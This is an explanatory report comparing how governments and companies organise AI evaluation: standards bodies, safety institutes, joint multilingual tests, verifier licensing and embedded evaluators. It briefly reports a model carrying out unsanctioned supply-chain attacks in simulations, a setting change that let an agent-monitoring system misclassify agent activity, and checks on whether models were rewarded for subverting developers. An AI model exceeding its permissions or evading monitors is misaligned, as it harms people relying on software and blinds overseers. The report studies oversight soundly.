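Harmonised standards used to deal mainly with physical safety, such as how easily a toy catches fire. The AI standards also deal with discrimination and other fundamental rights issues, and critics object that a technical committee should not decide how much bias is acceptable. The usual reply is that standards only specify methods. The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) supports this reply. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

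This leaves much of the decision to the company. For example, one maker of hiring software might accept a gap of two percentage points between how often its system wrongly rejects women and men, while another accepts ten. Both could follow the same procedure and keep equally good records. Neither could choose any limit it liked, because the draft includes guidance on setting criteria for fundamental rights and discrimination law still applies. But an inspector could find it much easier to check that a company has a limit than to say the limit is wrong.

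The choice of method can also favour one group over another. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified. The software selects 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones, whatever their sex. It picks 50 men, of whom 40 are qualified, and 32 women, of whom 16 are qualified. The software treats men and women equally when measured by its error rates, but an employer can trust its selections of women much less, because only 50% of them are qualified, compared with 80% of the men.

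Better engineering can reduce the errors, but as long as the software selects some unqualified people and the groups differ in this way, their results can't be equal on both measures. Prescribing one of the measures in a standard is therefore a decision about fairness, even if the standard sets no limit. JTC 21 is now drafting a standard on concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias, so its members will probably face this choice.

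### The American route

NIST itself writes much of the official US guidance on AI, with outside help. In February 2024 it launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities, nonprofits and other organisations. Members sign a research agreement and contribute expertise or tools, but NIST decides what to publish. A nonprofit can take part without the support of a national delegation, and a company can't gain votes by joining in several countries.

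In return, the government has more control over the consortium's agenda. In March 2025 Wired reported that a revised agreement for consortium members had dropped references to AI safety and fairness and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. A new administration could change the consortium's priorities within weeks of taking office, while JTC 21 spent more than a year arguing over one international standard.

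NIST has also tried to open up the earliest stage of standards work. In a pilot that began in 2025, it gathers public comments, writes a preliminary text called a "zero draft" and offers it to private standards bodies, which develop it further under their own rules. The first topics included documenting datasets and models, and testing AI systems. Academics can influence a zero draft by sending comments, without paying a fee or travelling. The companies that dominate many standards committees no longer choose the starting text, but they can still rewrite it later.

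NIST's best-known guidance, the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, is voluntary and creates no federal presumption of compliance. American companies can therefore ignore a text more easily than European companies can, whether it is good, weak or outdated.

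## Safety institutes built on universities and research networks

A government that wants a permanent source of technical advice can set up an AI safety institute instead of relying on standards committees, which depend on experts whose employers pay for their time. The international network of these institutes has ten members, which differ widely in how they divide work between civil servants and outside researchers. Britain's institute does most of its testing itself, while the American centre relies more on agreements with companies and research groups. Canada, Singapore, South Korea, France and India have given much of the work to existing research organisations.

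### Britain tests with its own staff

The UK's AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the science ministry, DSIT. It sets its own research agenda, negotiates with AI companies for access to their models, and employs most of the people who test those models, though it also buys some evaluations from contractors.

The AI Security Institute also decides what to publish. In 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it promised to release "a select portion" of its results and keep its methods confidential. It has since published unflattering results about named models. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A private evaluator hoping for more work from OpenAI might have hesitated to publish that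 finding.

Outside researchers add skills the AI Security Institute lacks or is short of. The institute worked with the security company Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, to study how computing budgets affect cyber tests. It also leads the Alignment Project, a grant programme for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The programme received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 of them, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60 after review by outside experts and a moderation board, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

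The grants let the institute draw on economists and mathematicians who would never join the civil service. The grantees propose their own projects, so the institute has less control over the results than over a contractor's tests. Some of the money comes from companies the institute evaluates. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed. One of the grants went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who is on the institute's advisory board. Nothing in the announcement suggests that he took part in the selection, but it doesn't describe how the institute handled the connection.

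Grant programmes are also easy to stop. The February 2026 announcement promised a second round that summer, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though other academic grants should follow.

### The American centre works through partners

The US centre, for example, divides work with the company Scale under a research agreement. The two announced their partnership in February 2025 and released their first benchmark, DualChem, 20 months later. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale then had experts assemble 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, tested about 30 leading models on them and published the results.

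The models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. They usually answered even after recognising that a question could have a harmful use. The government got a new test and still decides how to use it, but Scale's staff know best how they wrote and graded the questions. Under this type of agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but can't pay its partner, so a company needs another reason to do the work, such as a better reputation or future contracts.

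The centre's own position is unstable. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information relayed by Reuters (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

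Since the centre no longer publishes its research, the public may learn about its work mainly from its partners. That makes it harder for outsiders to compare Scale's account of DualChem with the government's.

### Institutes inside existing research bodies

Canada launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 and assigned part of the research to CIFAR, an organisation that funds scientists at universities and research institutes. In February 2026, CIFAR's programme funded four Canadian researchers' work in the British-led Alignment Project, according to Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta where two of them are fellows. Canada avoided the cost of a separate competition but shared control over which research questions it funded.

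In 2024, Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its safety institute. South Korea opened its institute the same year inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state-funded laboratory.

In January 2025, France grouped several existing bodies under one name, INESIA, rather than creating a new organisation. They include the computer science institute Inria, the national cybersecurity agency and the national testing laboratory. India announced a "hub and spoke" institute in the same month, with universities and research organisations as the spokes, but it isn't a member of the international network.

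Australia's institute belongs to a government department. For one of the network's joint tests, the department brought in researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

| Arrangement | Who sets the agenda | Who has model access | Who employs the testers | Who may publish |
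|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house (UK) | The institute | The institute, by agreement with companies | Mostly the government | The institute, within security and confidentiality limits |
| Research agreements (US) | The centre and its partners | The centre, by agreement with companies; Scale ran DualChem itself | The centre and its partners | Both, though the centre has stopped |
| Grants (part of Canada's work) | Researchers propose, funders choose | Usually no special access | Universities and research institutes | Normally the researchers |
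| Host body or network (Singapore, South Korea, France, India) | The government and the research bodies | The body that runs the test | Mostly the research bodies | Varies; members publish joint tests together |

An institute inside a university or laboratory can start quickly because the host already has staff, computers and a way of hiring people. A network like France's also gives officials several kinds of expertise without moving anyone to a new employer. But each body in the network keeps its own budget and priorities, so an AI evaluation may have to wait if, for example, the cybersecurity agency needs its best testers during a serious attack.

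### How institutes test models together

The network has published reports on three joint testing exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) uses these reports to record what each member did.

In the first exercise, a pilot in November 2024, the United States, Britain and Singapore tested one model, Llama 3.1 405B, on three benchmarks. The American institute ran a test in 14 languages and found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The report credits other members with unspecified "input".

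In February 2025 the members tested how well models follow safety rules in ten languages. They first discussed which categories of harm to cover. Singapore's institute used those categories to produce a guide for the human graders and a tool for calculating scores, and Japan's translated the questions. The exercise used more than 6,000 translated prompts. Singapore then tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, with these prompts on its own testing platform, Moonshot.

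An AI model graded the answers, and people then checked its grades. Kenyan staff, for example, checked the Swahili answers, and Canadian staff checked the Cantonese and Farsi ones. Each institute that checked answers wrote about its own languages, and Singapore led the overall analysis. Japan and Australia also ran their own tests, and Britain led a separate part on cybersecurity.

The human graders were essential. They disagreed with the automated grader more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and almost 19% of the time in Japanese. The Kenyan graders also noticed answers in which a model gave a disclaimer but then gave some of the harmful instructions. A grader that checked only for a refusal or a warning could count such an answer as safe.

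The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cyberattacks. The United States did not take part. The table is based on Adan and colleagues' records.

| Institute | Designed tasks or tests | Ran models | Translated or graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led fraud and data leaks | Yes | Wrote the grading guides |
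| UK | Led cybersecurity | Yes | None recorded |
| France | New tasks and tools | Yes | French |
| South Korea | New test variations | Yes | Korean |
| Australia | Extra measures | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Office | None recorded | Yes | None recorded |
| Japan | None recorded | None recorded | Japanese |
| Canada | None recorded | None recorded | Farsi |
| Kenya | Ten new tasks | None recorded | Swahili |

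Automated grading was much less reliable for agents. Its grades differed from human grades between 15% and 41% of the time, depending on which AI model did the grading. In most risk categories, the rate of disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The network had no member from India, where most Telugu and Hindi speakers live, and no Indian institute took part.

### A framework for judging independence

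Adan and colleagues asked when taking part in an evaluation gives an organisation real control over it. They work at the University of Oxford, the Centre for AI Security and Access, and the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa. Their framework has four dimensions: power, access, adequacy and independence.

Power over an AI evaluation can be divided into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is control over what gets tested and how. An evaluator may hold it fully, by deciding what counts as harm and how to score it, or may only contribute tasks within someone else's rules. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, funding and model access that the test needs.

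Access covers the terms on which an evaluator gets these resources, such as how long it can use them and whether it can renew. Adequacy covers whether the test is technically sound and fits the place it is meant to describe. A phishing test translated from English may be technically sound but miss the tricks criminals use in Nairobi. An evaluator is independent if it can choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and continue later without approval from whoever supplies the resources.

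Three researchers coded each case separately and then discussed their disagreements until they agreed. They rated independence as none, minimal, partial or high. Being named as a co-author didn't raise the rating. They counted a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource, because the evaluator controls it while the funding lasts, but counted free credits from a technology company as only partly the evaluator's own, because the company can withdraw them.

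### Twelve African projects

The researchers searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Two of the 12 are Kenya's contributions to the second and third joint exercises.

| Who controlled what | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders controlled the resources and all or part of the design | Second joint exercise | None |
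| | Third joint exercise | Minimal |
| | Georgia Tech and Google's test of medical models; Barcelona's fetal ultrasound study | Not assessed |
| Africans led the design, outsiders controlled the resources | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | Partial |
| Africans led the design and ran no models | Qhala's critique of a medical benchmark; Rwandan review of AI in universities | Assessed for the analysis only |
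| Africans led the design and partly controlled the resources | Lelapa AI's InkubaLM | Partial |
| Africans controlled both | Sunbird AI's speech recognition study; SAfriSenti's collection of tweets | High |

Money and hardware explain only part of this pattern. The Barcelona team trained its model on one ordinary graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans, and ten people from African institutions are co-authors, but they are credited only with collecting images. Sunbird, a Ugandan organisation, needed about 20 hours on high-end processors, which a foundation grant covered. The SAfriSenti team labelled more than 115,000 tweets in five languages with volunteers and no dedicated funding.

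The main finding is that projects that controlled their design but not their infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues admit that their definitions partly build in the link between infrastructure and independence, but they present this ceiling as a further finding from the cases. The definitions almost guarantee the ceiling as well. A project is rated only "partial" if it controls its design and publication but depends on resources that someone else can withdraw. A "high" rating also requires control over how the test runs, which a team using other people's infrastructure can hardly have.

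The cases still show how often evaluators rely on AI companies for access and what they lose as a result. The Uhura team, for example, wrote a benchmark in six African languages and tested OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' online services, partly with free credits from OpenAI. The team could see only the models' inputs and outputs, and either company could have ended the work by closing an account.

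Neither of the two highly rated projects had this problem. Sunbird trained the speech models it tested, and the SAfriSenti team adapted existing ones. Both projects show that a small team can control an entire evaluation, but a regulator mostly needs to test other organizations' models. Under the rule on withdrawable resources, the UK institute would also fall short for unreleased models, because the companies can refuse it access. The UK government is accepting similar dependence for its planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury.

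### Kenya and the EU AI Office

Kenya gained influence between the second and third exercises. In February 2025 its staff graded and analysed Swahili answers. By July they had also written ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, written the software tools the agents needed for them, and helped analyse the cyber tests. Kenyan staff are co-authors of both reports.

However, Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own methods. Of the four institutes besides the leaders that contributed substantially to the design, only Kenya's has no documented model runs. If its staff suspected that an agent had failed a phishing task because of a badly translated instruction, the quickest way to check would be to fix the translation and run the task again. No record shows that Kenya had the right or the means to do this without asking Singapore.

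The EU AI Office, by contrast, was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), but there is no record that it designed any of them. Adan and colleagues call this "execution without design". The Office could rerun a test and notice an unstable result, but it would have had more trouble telling whether the test measured the right thing, since others had chosen the tasks and the scoring.

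The two institutes therefore needed different help. Kenya could have checked its own tasks if it had more computing power and direct model access, while the AI Office needed people who could design tests and question other people's designs. The AI Office has since gained legal power to demand access to models and hired contractors to write tests, so the gap in its in-house design skills matters even more. Kenya has gained nothing comparable. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes an Africa-wide safety institute with its own access to advanced computing.

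### What the published reports leave out

Adan and colleagues relied on public documents and used informal conversations only to check their reading. "None recorded" means that no role appears in the report, and Kenya may have run models without documenting it. It is also unclear from the documents whether an institute wanted a different role. Canada, a rich country, has no documented model runs in any of the exercises either, so poverty alone can't explain the pattern. Canada may have chosen to concentrate on languages.

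Official accounts disagree on who led the third exercise. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Japan as a leader alongside Britain and Singapore, whereas Adan and colleagues list Japan only as a contributor that translated and graded. If the Australian account is right, Japan was a leader with no documented model runs, and the study's claim that the leaders ran the models in every exercise is wrong.

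The comparison between the African projects and the institutes is also imperfect because the researchers judged infrastructure authority inconsistently. For the institutes, they looked at whether and how an institute ran models. The Uhura team also ran models, but the researchers classed its infrastructure as external because companies controlled it. An institute that borrowed access could therefore seem to have more control than a university team in the same position. Kenya's work appears in both sets of cases, so the joint exercises aren't a fully separate test of the theory. The 12 projects may also be atypical, since the researchers could only study projects with enough public documentation.

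### Sharing control without losing comparability

Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. They also want multi-year funding, because none of the 12 projects had secured all three of dedicated computing, a permanent team and a long-term mandate. Kenya's institute has a team and a mandate, but there is no public record of it having dedicated computing.

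Singapore had good reason to run the main language tests itself. If ten institutes had each run the models with their own settings, a worse score in Swahili might have reflected different settings rather than a model's weakness in the language. Central testing makes results easier to compare, but one mistake in the platform affects every result.

The network could keep one central test run and give each participant the means to repeat part of it. Australia did something similar in February 2025, when it ran independent tests in Mandarin. Repeating a few hundred Swahili prompts on an open-weight model would cost far less than building a national testing centre and would let Kenyan staff find out for themselves whether an odd result came from the model, the translation or the grader.

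It may be a while before anyone tries this, because as of October 2026 the network had published no joint exercise since July 2025. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 and in Seoul in July 2026 to agree on good practice for evaluations. After the San Diego meeting, NIST (2026) said that the American centre would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for better measurement.

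## Licensed verifiers and evaluators embedded in companies

Safety institutes test models themselves or with partners. A government can instead leave the testing to private bodies that it licenses or designates as fit to do it. These are usually called independent verification organisations (IVOs).

In 2019 Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed an early version of this idea, which they called "regulatory markets" for AI. A government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. Competition can also reward leniency, so the government would measure the results and withdraw licences from regulators that fell short. Measuring results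 could work for car crashes, which happen often enough to count, but it would work much less well for an AI-assisted pandemic. Current proposals for IVOs therefore rely more on examining a verifier's staff and methods.

### From licence to report

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system could work. A designation body, which could be a government agency or a separate nonprofit, would examine an applicant's expertise, quality controls and conflicts of interest, and approve it only for certain kinds of work. For example, a verifier approved to test AI tutors for schools wouldn't automatically be approved to test a model's hacking skills.

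Suppose an approved verifier then assesses software that screens job applicants. Before testing, it writes a plan that names the software version, the question to be answered, the methods and the evidence it needs. It might ask the developer for training records and the employer for complaints from rejected applicants. The designation body checks that these requests are proportionate, and an arbitration authority settles any dispute with a binding decision. If important evidence is still missing, the verifier can report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so a company can't pass by withholding evidence.

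The finding covers only the version and use the verifier examined. A major update would need a new check, and a pass for screening warehouse staff wouldn't cover screening nurses. The company can fix problems and dispute findings, and the verifier retests any changes.

The designation body also supervises the verifier. It re-examines some evaluations at random, along with high-stakes ones and those that drew credible complaints. It can make the verifier repeat an analysis at its own expense, stop it from taking new work, or revoke its designation.

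Licensing reduces the number of specialists a government needs, because they can check a sample instead of testing every model. The government still needs some, because without them it could judge verifiers only by their paperwork.

### What American laws require

No American state has enacted the whole arrangement. The table draws on Kalkar and colleagues' survey of laws and bills as of October 2026.

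| Law or bill | Status | Who must undergo checks | Who approves verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody | Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Nobody; a pilot with up to five verifiers | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | No authority named |
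| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Nobody | Attorney General |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Developers of frontier models, twice a year | The US centre for AI standards |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | Commerce Department |

California licenses AI verifiers but does not require developers to hire them. An organisation can earn the state's designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Designated verifiers will have customers only if insurers, business clients or courts give companies a reason to seek verification. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

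In Connecticut, a company that passes verification can use the result as "evidentiary support" in civil cases, according to Kalkar and colleagues. For example, if someone sued over harm caused by an AI system, the company could cite the result in its defense. This gives companies a reason to pay for verification, but also a reason to prefer a lenient verifier to a strict one. The state sets the risk standards itself, which should limit how lenient a verifier can be.

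Illinois requires large developers to hire outside auditors but does not license the auditors. Developers must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the relevant section of the law, as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). That section also requires a company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The auditor therefore seems to check mainly whether the company obeys the law and has a proper framework, which is a narrower question than whether its models are safe.

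The Illinois law requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, but the company retains the auditor and so presumably pays it. The independence rule probably targets other financial ties, such as investments, because nobody could do the work if it banned audit fees. In the voluntary state schemes, companies that want verification will presumably also choose and pay the verifier.

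As introduced in July, the FRONTIER AI Act would have verifiers licensed through the Commerce Department check every six months that the largest developers were reducing catastrophic risks. A revised version would set up a regulator in the department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so verifiers may often have to check companies against their own promises.

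The earlier federal discussion draft would have protected verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. People harmed by a model that a careless verifier had passed could not have sued the verifier. The licensing body, the small American centre in the Commerce Department, would have had to deter carelessness on its own.

Anthropic circulated a weaker bill in Congress. Evaluators under the bill would need no licence, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The government could act only on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Software that wrongly rejected thousands of job applicants would fall far below that threshold.

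### How the AI Office plans to score evaluators

Companies that follow the EU's code of practice choose their own external evaluators. The AI Office doesn't license these evaluators, but it is developing a scoring system to judge whether a company's choice was acceptable.

The Office presented its proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026, attended by experts from 19 organisations, and published a report in October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes two groups of criteria, qualification and independence. The qualification criteria require both knowledge of the subject and skill in evaluating models. A virologist who has never tried to get past a chatbot's safeguards would have only the knowledge. The independence criteria require the evaluator to be free from the provider's managerial, financial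 and operational influence.

The participants responded positively to the proposal but raised concerns, asked for clarifications to the scoring, and commented on the criteria for financial and management independence. Financial independence is hard to define because an evaluator of frontier models has few possible clients. A firm that earned 40% of its income from one AI company would look dependent, but a strict limit on income from one client might exclude most of the experienced firms.

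Because the code makes an exception for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator, a high bar from the AI Office would leave fewer qualified evaluators and let more companies rely on their own tests. A low bar would let companies satisfy the code with weak or friendly evaluators. Scores would at least let the Office accept a strong biology group with a modest financial tie to a provider and treat its report with more caution.

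The AI Office chose the workshop's participants for their experience evaluating models or their work on AI governance, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). Some of them will presumably want companies to hire them under the criteria they discussed. The Office describes the October report as its current view, which may change. It also refers to communicating "parts of" the scoring system, so evaluators may never see all of it.

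### Why evaluators want to work inside companies

Most outside evaluators test a model through an online interface shortly before its release. They can miss dangers that arise earlier, while a company is training the model or using it for its own research. The evaluator Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

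In an embedded evaluation, outsiders get employee-like access to a company for an extended period. They usually work in its offices, where they can examine internal systems, read documents and question staff. Banks and nuclear plants already host inspectors this way. This can be safer for the company, because evaluators use its computers on its premises and it doesn't have to send them access credentials over the internet.

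METR piloted the method in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe one of the flaws the pilot exposed, in which changing a single setting made the system misclassify the agents' activity, leaving that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator who could only send prompts to a model would have had almost no chance of finding it.

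Placing evaluators inside a company isn't enough, though. When METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, they couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

### What the companies promised and what they agreed to

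In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished models themselves. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support.

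The comparison with banking is imperfect because a bank supervisor has legal powers, while an evaluator is there only with the company's permission. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

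A month later Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. It lists expertise and independence as criteria, and says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate.

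OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

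OpenAI gives the four groups "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomes the agreements and calls the partners credible, but says these resources fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He seems right, judging by OpenAI's wording. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under a White House accord on external evaluation and doesn't mention Altman's pledge.

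### Conditions for access and publication

Evaluators and researchers had meanwhile published their own conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the heads of several evaluation groups. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, give more detailed recommendations. The table compares both with the terms of Apollo's work at OpenAI.

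| Question | AI Evaluator Forum | Charnock and colleagues | Apollo's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of senior staff who do comparable risk assessments | Equal to that of staff who do similar work; the company explains any refusal | Selected models, data, systems and staff |
| Duration | Not specified | Continuous | Four months, with a team of six |
| Public reporting | Methods, findings, evidence and terms of access | Detailed reports at least every quarter | Two reports |
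| Redactions | Only for intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety | A narrow right; the evaluator says whether redactions matter to the conclusions | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |

The Forum also asks that evaluators do no other significant business with the companies they examine. Accenture, which sells AI services, may have trouble meeting that condition at Anthropic. The letter calls for evaluators to have funding that continues even if their conclusions are unflattering, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and direct access to company boards. Charnock and colleagues would add a route to a government body for serious concerns that the company fails to address.

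Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising the work around a company's own safety claims, with outsiders trying to verify or disprove each one. Apollo is examining four such claims at OpenAI, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. A specific claim is easier to disprove than a general assurance that a model is safe, but evaluators may spend less time on dangers the company has made no claims about. Apollo warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if companies give evaluators too little access or ignore their findings.

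The publication terms have caused the most trouble. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove the confidential evidence behind it. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't find the logs, Apollo can't publish the engineer's account. It can only report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers have called the conditions unacceptable.

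OpenAI has some reason for caution, since an employee can be mistaken or speak about something they only partly understand. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to describe the limits of its work. This right gives the public a partial safeguard, because readers will at least know that a gap exists.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that contracts could let a company withdraw from an evaluation before the results come out. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress a damaging report, which defeats most of the purpose. They argue more convincingly that voluntary embedded evaluation is unfair, because a company that lets evaluators in risks bad publicity and lawsuits, while one that refuses faces neither. Only a legal duty to admit evaluators would remove the advantage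 of refusing.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

METR's investigation of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows what evaluators can learn from deep access to a company and how little of it may reach the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's evaluators worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and their combined time equaled about half a year of one person's full-time work. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though the company gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

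METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When all developers' models are included, the figure is only 1.4. METR says this difference may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

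METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential details that could help its rivals move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

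Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because precise data on which training methods work would help competitors, and faster competitors could worsen the danger METR was studying. The redactions might well meet the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, which allow redactions for intellectual property. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The redactions therefore keep other experts from seeing the kind of evidence where their help could be most useful.

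The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement, and some evidence suggests that METR is willing to contradict its host. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic then gave METR deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released alongside the November assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

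METR could also compare the company's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a best estimate just below two in a confidential version and said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An evaluator who tested only the released model could not have noticed the difference between the public and confidential versions.

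Five days after METR's publication, Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Whether METR's findings prompted the decision is unclear.

No regulator was involved in this case. A government official would have needed a legal power to demand the redacted evidence, such as the one the AI Office has for models covered by the AI Act. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. A standing duty to give regulators an unredacted copy would be simpler, but they would have to keep it secure and have someone who could understand it.

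### Two plans for an auditing profession

Voluntary access depends on each company's goodwill, so two groups of researchers have proposed permanent institutions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that private auditors examine each leading AI company as a whole, including its security, governance and internal use of models. The audits would cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

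They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, roughly the best practice of early 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. Level 2, the near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires more confidential information and a broader look at the company. METR's autumn work seems close to level 2 in access, although it addressed a single question. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out material deception by the company.

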